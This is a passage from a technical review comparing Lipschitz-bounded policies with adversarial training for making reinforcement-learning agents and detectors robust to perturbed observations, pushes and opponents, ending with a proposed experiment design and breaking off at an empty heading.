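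J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −[ 1/(1−γ) ] · E[ A(s, a) ] + [ 2γ·A_max/(1−γ)² ] · E[ D_TV(π, π_wc) ].

Here s is a state the agent visits without an attack, a is an action it takes under attack, A is the advantage, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The first term, which is RADIAL's loss without the clipping, measures how much worse the attacked actions are in the states the agent normally visits. But an attack also leads the agent into other states, where this estimate may be wrong. The second term allows for that error and is small when the attack barely changes the action probabilities. SA-Reg penalises the same change in probabilities.

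WocaR's inequality has the same structure. Its first term uses the worst-case value of the agent's actions, and its second multiplies the change in probabilities by 4·R_max/(1−γ)². With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that constant is 40,000, twice the one in the simple SA-Reg bound. The first term can offset at most half of the second, so WocaR's inequality is never tighter than the simple one. RADIAL's is usually tighter only if no single action changes the return by much more than one step's reward, which is unlikely for a robot that can fall over. The inequalities give a reason to combine the losses, but they cannot be used to predict how much the combination will help.

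The experiments show large gains on two of the three robots. The table gives the natural return and the lowest return under 2,328 learned attackers.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
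| WocaR alone | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

On Walker2d, each method did badly alone, and both combinations had a worst return more than seven times that of any single method. On Hopper, the combinations did about as well as SA-Reg alone, so the penalty explains most of the gain there. Adding the penalty on Walker2d lowered WocaR's natural return by about 1,600 points but raised RADIAL's by about 1,500. The penalty added only about 8 minutes of training time for RADIAL and 16 for WocaR, presumably because both methods already compute the output bounds it needs.

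The weight κ that Andam and colleagues adjust during training, instead of fixing it in advance, comes from a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ η · |J(π)|.

C is the right-hand side of one of the inequalities, and η is the fraction of the return that the agent may lose to an attack. Andam and colleagues call the resulting methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the simple bound, and RaC-Radial uses the one above. A third version, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

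RaC-Radial had the highest worst return of any method on Hopper (1,487) and Walker2d (4,644), but its 3,728 on HalfCheetah was lower than the 4,028 RADIAL reached without any penalty. RaC-Mono reached 4,670 on HalfCheetah but only 1,603 on Walker2d, far below WocaR with a fixed SA-Reg penalty. A stricter limit was not always safer. Under Robust Sarsa on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 888 with η at 10% and 4,680 with η at 20%.

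The constraint probably acts more as a schedule for κ than as a real limit. With γ = 0.99, the simple bound is so loose that a tolerance of 20% requires the average change in probabilities to stay below 0.001. Few useful policies could achieve this with the budgets in these tests. To stabilize training, Andam and colleagues also rescale the gradients and leave out the terms for the change between successive policies, so the final agent has no guarantee.

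### Could the architecture replace the penalty?

If RADIAL and WocaR work better when the action probabilities can't change much, a Lipschitz-bounded policy might help by limiting those changes, even for observations that never occur in training. It would also provide the output bounds that RADIAL and WocaR need, without a layer-by-layer calculation.

A Lipschitz bound might also make adversarial training easier. Li and colleagues found that training against the strongest attacker can stall at a mediocre policy, and that a weaker attacker helps the agent get past such points. A Lipschitz bound weakens every attacker, because none can move the action by more than L·ε. However, policies with a small L learn slowly, which would further lengthen ATLA's training, since ATLA already needs extra episodes.

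An architectural constraint may not work as well as the penalty. The inequalities depend on how much the action probabilities change, and a bound on how far the mean action shifts limits that change only if the policy stays random enough. If an attack shifts the mean torque by 0.1, the probabilities change by up to 0.08 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but by up to 0.38 when it is 0.1. PPO policies often become less random as they learn, so the same L would give a weaker limit late in training.

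The usual attack budgets are also large for a network with an ℓ2 bound. On HalfCheetah, the attacker can change each of the 17 readings by up to 0.15, for a total ℓ2 change of up to 0.62. Even a policy with L = 1 could change a motor command by up to 0.62, in a range of −1 to 1. A smaller L might prevent the robot from running at all.

Nobody has tested whether the architecture could replace the penalty. Andam and colleagues used only ordinary networks for their agents, so SA-Reg's gains don't show how a Lipschitz-bounded network would behave under the same losses.

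### Combinations in image recognition

Brau and colleagues explain that a network's Lipschitz constant can be limited by design, but wide margins come from training. The two methods might therefore work together, since adversarial training could in principle widen the margins of a network whose Lipschitz constant is already fixed.

Most image research compares the methods instead of combining them. *LiST* tested both on CIFAR-10, using similar 18-layer networks and AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. PGD adversarial training gave 87.0% accuracy without an attack and 61.9% under attack. The Lipschitz network closest to it without an attack, at L = 32, had 86.7% accuracy and fell to 41.9% under attack. The most robust Lipschitz network had 53.0% accuracy under attack but only 76.9% without one. It had robustness certificates for 63.1% of the images at a smaller budget of 36/255, while the adversarially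 trained network had none. For these classifiers, a Lipschitz bound provided proofs of robustness but did not replace adversarial training.

The most direct test of a combination is in object detection, where a network draws a box around each object and names it. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) applied adversarial training to an ordinary detector, SSD, and to SLipSSD, a version made of Lipschitz-constrained layers. It scored each detector from 0 to 100 on a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The detectors trained against two attacks, one aimed at the labels and one at the boxes. The test used those two attacks and four that the detectors had not trained against, all with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

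| Detector | No attack | Label attack | Box attack | Four unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 to 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarial training | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 to 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 to 53.7 |

The combination scored 1.6 to 15.3 points higher than adversarial training alone on the four unseen attacks and slightly lower on the two attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, and combining them did make the detector less dependent on which attacks it had trained against. But the combined detector had a lower worst-case score over all six attacks, 13.2 against 15.1 for adversarial training alone, and it scored 2.9 points lower without an attack.

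SLipSSD also has no certificate. To improve accuracy, Lébé and colleagues left the part that draws the boxes unconstrained and scaled up the other layers, which raises the Lipschitz constant. The stricter version, LipSSD, was more robust than SLipSSD when neither was adversarially trained, but they didn't apply adversarial training to LipSSD. Training a Lipschitz-constrained detector took about twice as long as training an ordinary one, not including the time needed to generate attacks.

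Other results suggest limits to what training can add. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) found that giving more weight to a loss term for wide margins did not widen a Lipschitz network's margins beyond a certain size, and attributes this to the network's limited capacity. Adversarial training may have the same limit. The paper also tested an ℓ2-bounded classifier against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The classifier kept 68.8% accuracy when each pixel could change by 2/255, but only 21.0% at 8/255, where a network trained for ℓ∞ certificates kept 35.7%. Training the ℓ2-bounded network against ℓ∞ attacks might improve its accuracy under them, but the paper's figures do not include this combination.

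*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder way to combine the two. The Muon training algorithm makes each update to a weight matrix nearly orthogonal, so each update can raise the layer's largest singular value by at most about the step size. With a step size of 0.01, 1,000 updates can add at most about 10. This slows the growth of the Lipschitz constant during adversarial training but doesn't set a bound in advance. Yan and colleagues report benefits only in some settings.

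*LipShiFT* (2025), on a Lipschitz-constrained transformer for images, also mentions "adversarially training" the network, but this appears to mean training it on additional augmented images. The gains on CIFAR-100, about 1.2 points in accuracy and 1.6 in certified accuracy, are therefore evidence that more data helps.

Better results on unseen attacks, like the detector's, would help agents, since an agent trained with ATLA can overfit to its own attacker. But the detector's results may not carry over, because an attack on an agent changes which situations it meets next, while an attack on a detector changes only one answer. The detector's unseen attacks also differ mainly in the mistake they aim for, such as hiding an object or giving it the wrong name, whereas an agent has to withstand attackers that plan over hundreds of steps.

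Too much smoothness also affects an agent differently. A detector that is too smooth misses some objects but still finds others, whereas a pendulum policy whose L is too small cannot keep the rod upright at all, even with adversarial training. Finally, a detector trains on a fixed set of correctly labelled photographs, while an agent collects its own data. If a bounded policy under attack fails early in every episode, it may never reach the states from which it could learn to do better.

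### Does adversarial training make a network smoother?

There is some evidence that adversarial training already lowers a network's sensitivity, in which case a Lipschitz bound might add little. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) studies networks built from the steps of an optimisation algorithm, such as one that reconstructs a signal from a few measurements. Adversarial training gave such a network a smaller Lipschitz constant than ordinary training did, although the loss had no term for reducing it. These networks have a simple structure that links the constant directly to the learned parameters, so the result may not extend to ordinary policies.

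*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares local Lipschitz estimates, which cover only inputs within a given radius of a test point, for a robustly trained network and an ordinary one. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the robust network had smaller estimates and failed less often under attack. But it was trained with a penalty on its gradients, which is a smoothness penalty, so the result doesn't show the effect of training on attacked inputs.

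Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for adversarially trained agents. SA-Reg should make a policy smoother near the states it visits, but training could also lower the penalty by making the policy more random. An agent that trains against a learned attacker may become more robust without becoming smoother, for example by walking with a wider stance that tolerates bad actions. In that case, a Lipschitz bound would still be useful.

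A measurement of an agent's Lipschitz constant would have to distinguish smoothness near visited states from smoothness everywhere. For policies with discrete actions, it would also have to account for the scale of the action scores. Torques have fixed units, so for robots the constant can be compared directly between a Lipschitz-constrained policy and an adversarially trained one, provided both receive observations on the same scale.

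## Does smoothness help against threats other than altered observations?

A Lipschitz bound is meant to protect against attackers who make small changes to the agent's observations. Other threats change the agent's body, actions or surroundings while its observations stay correct, or they change the observations by far more than any usual ε.

### Pushes, changed dynamics and interference with actions

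A push changes the true state, and the sensors then report the new state correctly. The agent has to react to it, so a limit on the strength of its reaction can do harm. Take the earlier system whose state x grows by 20% at every step while the policy pushes back with u = −kx, so that its Lipschitz constant is k. If a push of size at most w hits the system at every step, then

x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w,

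and the worst steady error is w / (1 − |1.2 − k|). An attacker who adds up to w to the policy's action after the policy has chosen it produces the same equation, so the same numbers apply to interference with actions. The dynamics can also differ from those in training, for example because a real motor is weaker or stronger than the simulated one.

| k | Worst steady error from pushes | Motor at half strength | Motor at 1.5 times its strength |
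|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10w | x grows without limit | stable |
| 1.2 | w | stable | stable |
| 2 | 5w | stable | x swings ever wider |

The policy with k = 0.3 let x drift 2.5 times as far as the policy with k = 1.2 under false readings, and ten times as far under pushes. A low gain helps when the motor is stronger than expected and, as the pendulum policies with L = 4 showed, when there is delay. But no choice of L protects against a weak motor, because L only limits how strongly the policy reacts, and a weak motor calls for a stronger reaction.

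The bound also gives only a weak guarantee against pushes. Compare two runs of this system, one of which has just received a push. If we know only that the policy has L = 1.2, we can conclude that the gap between the runs grows by at most a factor of 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 per step. In fact, the policy with k = 1.2 closes the gap in one step. The bound limits the size of the policy's reaction but not its direction, so the calculation has to assume that the reaction always widens the gap.

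Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, run into the same problem in a formula for walking robots with false readings. The lost return is at most proportional to

H · L_r · (L_f)^H · L · ε,

where H is the number of steps, L_r is the sensitivity of the reward, and L_f is the most that the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states in one step. If L_f is 1.02, then 200 steps multiply an error by about 52. The published proof also leaves out the way a drifted state changes the policy's later actions. With that effect included, the factor per step becomes L_f · (1 + L), which more than doubles the error at every step when L = 1. A useful guarantee against pushes needs a model of the physics, as in the safety certificates of Wang, Wu and Singh.

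### Large but natural-looking image changes

A person still sees the same scene when a camera image becomes brighter, shifts sideways or rotates slightly, but these changes are very large in the numbers the policy receives. Brightening an Atari observation by a tenth of the range changes all 28,224 numbers by 0.1, which is an ℓ2 change of 16.8. Two Pong observations that call for opposite moves can be only 4 apart, as in the earlier ball example, so no policy that gets both right can have an ℓ2 certificate that covers the change in brightness.

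An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.1 would cover it, and is possible in principle, but would not cover a shift. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, so a certificate that covered the shift would require the policy to take the same action for every image. A useful limit would have to apply to the number of pixels shifted or the angle of rotation, not to changes in pixel values.

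Adversarial training has the same limitation if its attacker stays within a small ε. The failures Korkmaz found in robustly trained agents suggest this is a practical problem.

### Errors linked over time

If a robot's estimate of its own tilt is off by two degrees now, it will probably be off by about two degrees a moment later. An attacker who imitates such persistent errors has less freedom than one who can pick any error within ε at every step, so every guarantee against the freer attacker still holds.

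Linked errors can still do more harm than random noise, because steady errors hurt smooth policies most. In the one-number system with k = 0.3, a constant reading error of ε moves x by 3ε, but one that reverses sign at every step moves it by only 0.16ε. With k = 2, the constant error moves x by 1.1ε and the reversing one by 10ε. A test that uses only fast random noise will therefore make a smooth policy look better than it is.

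In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tended to produce errors that flip between extremes, which real sensors rarely do. They made the attacker smoother by adding a Lipschitz penalty on its own network, computed as the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms. The smoother attacker still made ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over in simulation. On flat ground and with small disturbances, similar attacks also toppled a controller that had been used in a demanding underground robotics competition.

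Xu and colleagues define linked errors by a limit on how much the error p may change from one step to the next:

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α · ‖p_{t−1}‖.

The limit ε̄ on the change between consecutive errors grows with the size of the previous error, at a rate set by α, so the attack starts small and builds up. Each error must also stay within ε. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, it has no effect, because two errors within ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

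The tests use a simulated ball and car that must follow a circle or run down a corridor without leaving a safe region. Each violation adds to a safety cost. One agent trained against a "max-cost" attacker, which picks the reading expected to cause the highest cost. The other used the proposed method, TCRL, which estimates the worst-case cost under linked errors.

| Task | Max-cost training: under max-cost attack | Max-cost training: under linked attack | TCRL: under max-cost attack | TCRL: under linked attack |
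|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball, run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car, circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car, run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

On all four tasks, each agent beat the other under the attack it was built for. Under linked errors, the cost of the agent trained against the max-cost attacker was about three times as high on the ball's circle task and six times as high on its run task, but did not clearly rise with the car. Many of the standard deviations are as large as the averages. The linked attacker targets reward as well as cost, so the link over time may not explain the whole difference. Neither agent had a Lipschitz bound.

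### Opponents

In a game or on a crowded street, other agents also affect what the agent sees. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who add small errors to a policy's inputs from those who control an opponent and so influence the policy's observations indirectly. The opponent plays within the rules and the agent's readings are accurate, but the opponent's play leads the agent into situations the agent handles badly.

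Suppose a Pong agent has trained only against an opponent that follows the ball. A new opponent waits at the edge of the screen and returns the ball at angles the agent has rarely seen, so the agent misjudges these returns and loses. A Lipschitz bound cannot rule this out, for two reasons.

The bound limits how much the policy's outputs can differ between two inputs, and it loosens as the inputs get further apart. If a paddle covers 32 pixels and moves to a position that doesn't overlap the old one, 64 pixels change in each of the four frames, for an ℓ2 distance of 16. With L = 10, the vector of action scores can differ by as much as 160 from its value in the familiar situation, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

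More fundamentally, the bound contains no information about which action is right. It limits how much the agent's output in a new situation can differ from its output in a nearby familiar one. This may help if the same action is right in both, but otherwise it makes the mistake harder to correct. There is also no ε for a certificate to cover, because the observation is accurate.

Adversarial training suits this threat better, since the attacker in a scheme like ATLA can control the other player instead of the agent's observations. The agent can then learn from the unusual situations it meets, but it meets only those that its training opponents find.

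### Adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks

Shi and colleagues show how narrow the protection from adversarial training can be. They commanded a simulated ANYmal robot to walk forwards at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground, and trained an attacker to push its body with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The first attacker could push sideways in only one direction, and it learned to make the robot fall. They then fine-tuned the walking policy under these pushes. When they trained a new attacker that could push from either side, the robot fell again, mostly because of pushes from the side not covered in fine-tuning.

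They designed this case to illustrate the method, and nobody would deliberately train a robot against pushes from only one side. But a real robot faces combinations of pushes, slips, wrong tilt estimates and awkward commands, and a designer can't list them all. Shi and colleagues also warn that adding attacks to too many of the training runs makes the policy overcautious. An attack can also be unfamiliar because it is bigger than those in training, as with the docking spacecraft in the study by Wang, Wu and Singh.

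A Lipschitz bound can't overfit to a list of attacks, but against pushes the case for smooth policies has to rest on experiments.

### Smooth policies on walking robots

Most of these experiments come from robotics, where researchers limit the policy's sensitivity mainly to stop the robot from shaking and to make the policy work on hardware. Simulated motors usually deliver any torque instantly, which real motors can't do, so a policy trained in simulation learns to switch its commands rapidly, and this makes the real robot shake. Some researchers also push the robot, load it or walk it over rough ground, but none of the tests described below includes an attacker that searches for the robot's weaknesses.

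**Gradient penalties.** *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) applied the penalty on the gradient of the log-policy to four humanoids: the Fourier GR1T1 and GR1T2, the Unitree H1 and the small Berkeley Humanoid. It compared the penalty in simulation with three alternatives: smoothness rewards, which subtract points for sudden movements; a low-pass filter, which damps fast changes in the commands; and no smoothing. Action jitter measures how abruptly the commands change, and task return measures how well the robot follows the requested speed.

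| Method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 3.21 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.7 | 28.9 |

The penalty reduced jitter by more than 90% and task return by about 10%. The three smoothing methods had nearly the same return, given the spread between training runs, so the penalty's advantage is less jitter and fewer settings to tune. Too large a weight on the penalty slowed learning, and the penalty does not guarantee a bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant. The policies also worked on real robots, which Chen and colleagues show recovering from external forces and crossing uneven ground.

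**Spectral normalisation.** Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, limited each layer of the policy network for the humanoid robot TOCABI. Their aim was again to prevent abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot follow. They proposed the method as a replacement for the gradient penalty, which needs a lot of GPU memory during training, and found that the two performed similarly. They did not test pushes or attacks. The loose bound that kept small-L policies from winning at Pong could also hamper a walking robot that needs to react quickly.

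*Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* builds the constraint into the policy network and adds a second network that adjusts the local Lipschitz constant as the robot moves. The adjustment is meant to balance performance against robustness to sensor noise and external disturbances, and it lets the policy react sharply when it has to. However, the guarantee is only as strong as the largest constant that the second network may choose.

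**Task-specific compliance bounds.** The work in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (March 2026) starts from how far the robot should give way when something pushes it. In this robot, as in many others, the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple controller pulls the joint towards the target like a spring. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is

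K_eq = K_p · (1 − 0.25 · J),

where K_p is the stiffness of the spring, J is how fast the policy's output changes with the joint's position, and 0.25 is the scale of the output. Suppose K_p is 100. A policy that ignores the joint's position has J = 0 and a stiffness of 100. With J = 2, the target moves along with the joint and the stiffness falls to 50. With J = −2, it rises to 150. Lowering L towards 0 therefore drives the stiffness towards 100, not towards 0, and a robot that yields more than its own springs do needs a fairly sensitive policy. The researchers accordingly limit the stiffness itself, separately for each direction, instead of limiting J. They enforce this with a penalty, so the limit is not guaranteed.

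They trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and compared them with one policy that had no such limit and another that had a single Lipschitz target of 2. They report that a target much below 2 made the robot unstable, which is further evidence that a useful policy needs some minimum sensitivity. The baseline without a limit had no penalty on jerky actions and only a tenth of the usual weight on other motion penalties, so a standard controller might have shaken less than this baseline did.

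In simulation, they pushed the standing robot's pelvis with 150 newtons for 0.05 seconds. According to the plot's caption, the stiff policy returned to its starting position, while the compliant policy moved further and settled elsewhere (a sentence in the text reverses the two). The policy with the single Lipschitz target behaved like the stiff one. They also hung a constant load of 40 newtons on the left hand. Measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre for the policy with a limit of 1,000, but about 400 for the policy with a limit of 200, twice its limit.

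When a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the real robot's right hand was dropped, the hand stopped swinging after 1.2 seconds with the compliant policy and 2.4 seconds with the unlimited baseline. When the robot stepped on and off foam pads, its typical rotation rate was 0.25 with the compliant policy and 0.47 with the baseline. The hardware results don't include the policy with the single Lipschitz target, so they don't show whether an ordinary Lipschitz limit would have done as well.

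*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko et al., 2026) also uses the G1 but limits the robot's movements instead of its policy's sensitivity. Its method, DeCap, sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on speed, acceleration, torque and the rate of change of commands. For example, arm joints may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and leg joints at up to 600. Once a joint reaches 70% of a limit during training, the episode becomes more likely to end, and if it ends, the agent loses its future rewards.

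A motion limit differs from a Lipschitz bound or a gradient penalty. It limits how much the commands change from one moment to the next, while a Lipschitz bound limits how much they would differ if the readings differed. A policy can move gently through every state in training and still react violently to a false reading that did not occur there. The motion limits also apply only during training.

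In simulation, DeCap's commands to the upper body changed at an average rate of 0.65 radians per second, compared with 1.76 for the gradient penalty and 1.72 for smoothness rewards. For the lower body, the rates were 5.02, 8.75 and 5.92. DeCap had a higher task return than the gradient penalty (35.0 against 30.7) but followed the requested speed slightly less accurately. It also returned to that speed after being pushed, with pushes applied every four seconds.

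Panchal and colleagues tested DeCap, smoothness rewards and an older constraint method on the real robot, but did not test the gradient penalty there. On grass, the torso typically rotated at 0.38 radians per second with DeCap and 0.55 with smoothness rewards. The rates were closer on carpet (0.32 and 0.34) and on gravel (0.49 and 0.58), where results varied widely. With a 1.2-kilogram load in one hand, DeCap completed every run without help, while the operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy from becoming unstable.

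Zeng and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with plain PPO on a simulated G1 walking over uneven ground with random sensor noise. With the noise in its terrain map at twice the training level, the robot with the gradient penalty scored 5.8 for distance travelled and the plain PPO robot 0.1. With noise on all its sensors at a hundredth of the standard level, the scores were 4.9 and 0.2. Plain PPO failed even with almost no noise, so it probably never learned to walk on this ground, and the comparison is weak evidence about robustness. Zeng and colleagues' own method, which penalises an extra network unless the gap between its internal descriptions of two states shrinks over time, scored higher than both, at 7.0 and 7.2.

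*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the gradient penalty with pushes on hardware. It is a method for the Noetix N2, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall that weighs 33 kilograms. Shen and colleagues trained the robot with the penalty and with random pushes of 50 to 300 newtons, and it completed a 100-metre obstacle course at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025. They tested the method without its observation-noise filter and without its imitation of human movement, but they did not test it without the penalty or without the pushes, so nobody knows how much the penalty or the pushes contributed.

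## Which experiments would settle whether one can replace the other?

Nobody has run the experiments that would answer the question, but they aren't hard to describe. "Replace" and "supplement" cover six separate claims, and each needs its own test. For example, a Lipschitz bound could fail to replace adversarial training on a robot but still reduce the computation it needs.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
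|---|---|
| 1. With ordinary training, a bounded policy matches the worst-case return of an adversarially trained one at equal natural return. | At that natural return, an adversarially trained policy keeps clearly more under attack than every bounded policy, whatever the L. |
| 2. The two together beat either one alone. | At every natural return, some uncombined policy does at least as well as the combined ones. |
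| 3. The bound lets a weaker or cheaper attacker suffice in training. | Weakening the training attacker costs a bounded policy as much worst-case return as it costs an unconstrained one. |
| 4. Bounded policies hold up better at larger ε and in norms that training did not use. | Outside the training conditions, their return falls as fast as that of adversarially trained policies. |
| 5. Certificates cover enough visited states to matter. | At the ε of the attack tests, few episodes have a certificate for every decision. |
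| 6. The gains survive on hardware. | With the same false readings, a real robot falls as often with the bounded policy as with the others. |

Claim 2 has the nearest precedents, SortRL-RADIAL, which was tested on a single game, and *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains agents to reach their goals without colliding. The second method attacks the inputs in part of each training batch, adds SA-Reg, and penalizes the difference between the policy's action probabilities at an observation and at a randomly shifted copy of it. Under gradient attacks, the resulting policy changed its actions less often than an ordinary PPO policy. But the penalty only encourages smoothness and doesn't guarantee a bound, so the method doesn't combine adversarial training with a Lipschitz-bounded network.

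### One experiment for the first four claims

The experiment crosses five networks (unconstrained, spectral normalisation, Cayley, Sandwich and SortNet) with four training methods (ordinary PPO, SA-Reg, RADIAL and PA-ATLA) on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. This gives 20 conditions per robot, or 60 in total. For each robot, one condition is the unprotected baseline, three use adversarial training alone, four use a Lipschitz bound alone, and twelve combine the two.

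Published scores can't fill in any of these cells because they aren't comparable across papers. Li et al. and Andam et al. both tested RADIAL on HalfCheetah with ε = 0.15, and its worst return was 1,327 in one paper and 4,028 in the other. For SA-Reg the figures were 1,443 and 3,796. One paper reports the median of 17 agents and the other the best agent from a search over settings, and they use different code. A Lipschitz bound could easily have a smaller effect than these differences, so a single team has to train and attack all the agents in the same way.

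Each cell needs a curve of worst-case return against natural return, because a single point can favour either method. On HalfCheetah, for example, a user who needs a natural return of at least 4,500 should pick the SA-Reg agent that Andam and colleagues trained, while one who accepts 4,000 should pick their RADIAL agent. Varying L gives the curve for the bounded networks. For the unconstrained networks, the curve comes from varying the weight κ or, for PA-ATLA, the budget of the training attacker.

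Five values of L, each a fixed multiple of the one before, would probably be enough. The smallest should be tight enough to lower the natural return, and the largest so loose that it changes nothing. Short training runs without attackers can find both values. A SortNet policy's bound is in the ℓ∞ norm and a Sandwich policy's is in the ℓ2 norm, so the experiment has to compare their curves rather than policies with equal L.

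Claims 1 and 2 can then be tested without further training. The test of claim 1 compares the bounded networks under ordinary training with the unconstrained network under the other three methods. The test of claim 2 compares bounded networks trained with those three methods against both groups. The results for the unconstrained network should also include RADIAL combined with SA-Reg, which was much stronger on Walker2d than either method alone. If no bounded network combined with another method beats that, a user can gain at least as much without changing the network.

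Claim 3 needs a second version of some cells with a cheaper attacker. For SA-Reg, the cheaper attacker could be power iteration, which Andam and colleagues added to their code. Let R(x) be the difference between the action distributions at the true state s and at a reading x. The method starts from a random direction d, takes one gradient at a tiny distance ξ from s, and jumps to the edge of the budget:

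d ← sign( ∇R(s + ξd) ), then use the reading s + εd.

One step of power iteration estimated the largest change better than ten steps of the usual noisy search. The experiment would replace the layer-by-layer output limits with power iteration and check whether this hurts the Sandwich policy less than the unconstrained one. SA-Reg would save little time, since computing those limits took 0.6 of its 2.19 training hours. PA-ATLA spends most of its time collecting data, so a faster version could train its attacker for a quarter of the usual steps.

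A bounded policy has a known limit, L·ε, on how far an attack can move its output. Using that limit in the SA-Reg penalty gives ½(L·ε)²/σ², which is the same for every setting of the weights, so training could lower it only by making the policy more random. The bounded cells therefore still need power iteration or layer-by-layer limits to compute the SA-Reg penalty.

To test claim 4, one should retrain the attackers but not the agents, first at 1.5 and 2 times the original ε and then in other norms. The ℓ2 norm favours Cayley and Sandwich policies, whose bounds are in that norm, just as ℓ∞ favours the adversarially trained ones. A single faulty sensor is a useful third case. On HalfCheetah, an error of 0.62 in one reading has the same ℓ2 size as errors of 0.15 in all 17, but it is far outside the perturbations used to train the SA-Reg, RADIAL and PA-ATLA policies.

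### Making the cells comparable

A fair experiment would report two comparisons, one at equal parameter count and one with each network at the size that suits it. Barbara and colleagues matched their pendulum policies by parameter count. The ordinary HalfCheetah network has two layers of 64 neurons and about 5,700 trainable parameters. A Sandwich network reaches that number with about 39 neurons per layer. SortNet reaches it with 64, because each of its neurons has one trainable bias per input. But SortNet may need far more neurons than the others, since Nie and colleagues gave it more than a million parameters even for tasks like CartPole.

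Every cell should get its own search over training settings, with the same number of trials, since reusing an ordinary network's settings, as Barbara and colleagues did, probably makes bounded policies perform worse at small L. Andam and colleagues' search for SA-Reg covered at least 24 combinations of κ, learning rate and a bonus for random actions. They first tested each agent against 20 random attackers to discard fragile ones, which takes about 12 CPU-hours per agent, based on the average computing time per attacker.

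After the search has chosen the settings, the study should train five agents with new random seeds and report all five results, so that the selection doesn't inflate the reported scores.

Normalising each robot's readings with one fixed set of statistics from a pilot run would give L and ε the same physical meaning in every cell.

The study should search attacker settings separately for each agent, following the protocol with 2,328 attackers per agent. If SA-RL hurts a Lipschitz-bounded policy far more than the other attacks do, the study should check for misleading gradients.

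Lipschitz-bounded policies learn more slowly when the bound L is small, so the study should report the return after 2 million steps and again once learning has levelled off. A policy that catches up only after 6 million steps may match an adversarially trained one, but it won't have saved any training time.

### Separating the architecture from the teacher and the margin loss

SortNet is hard to include in this design because the layer averages it subtracts drift during reinforcement learning. One possible fix is to train a SortNet student to copy an ordinary PPO teacher, freeze the averages, and then continue with each of the four training methods. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the Lipschitz bound, but nobody seems to have tried this. If it fails, the SortNet cells can only hold students of four different teachers, and the other networks would need to copy the same teachers for a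 fair comparison.

The margin loss needs a separate test on tasks with discrete actions, because there is no margin between actions when a robot's torques are continuous. The Atari games RoadRunner and BankHeist would suit, since adversarially trained agents score well on them and the differences between methods are large. For each game, one DQN teacher would record 100,000 decisions, and six student networks would learn to copy them. The students would cover three architectures (unconstrained, Sandwich and SortNet), each trained with and without the margin loss.

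The loss can't be the same formula for all three. Brau and colleagues show why with an image classifier. An unconstrained network had a margin of 10.2 on one picture and lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a bounded network certified the same picture up to about 0.24. Widening the raw margin of an unconstrained network therefore says little about its robustness. Its loss should widen the smallest margin that any allowed observation could produce, using layer-by-layer limits. For the bounded students, a suitable loss is

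max( 0, √2·L·ε − margin ),

with ε in the ℓ2 norm. For SortNet, the threshold is 2ε with ε in the ℓ∞ norm. Both losses stop pushing once the certificate is large enough.

If the unconstrained student trained with the worst-case margin loss does as well as SortNet trained with its own margin loss, SortRL's advantage came from the teacher and the loss. If SortNet does well when trained only to copy the teacher, the advantage came from the architecture. I suspect the result will fall between these two, because Brau and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz-bounded network trained without regard to margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

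### Certificates and hardware

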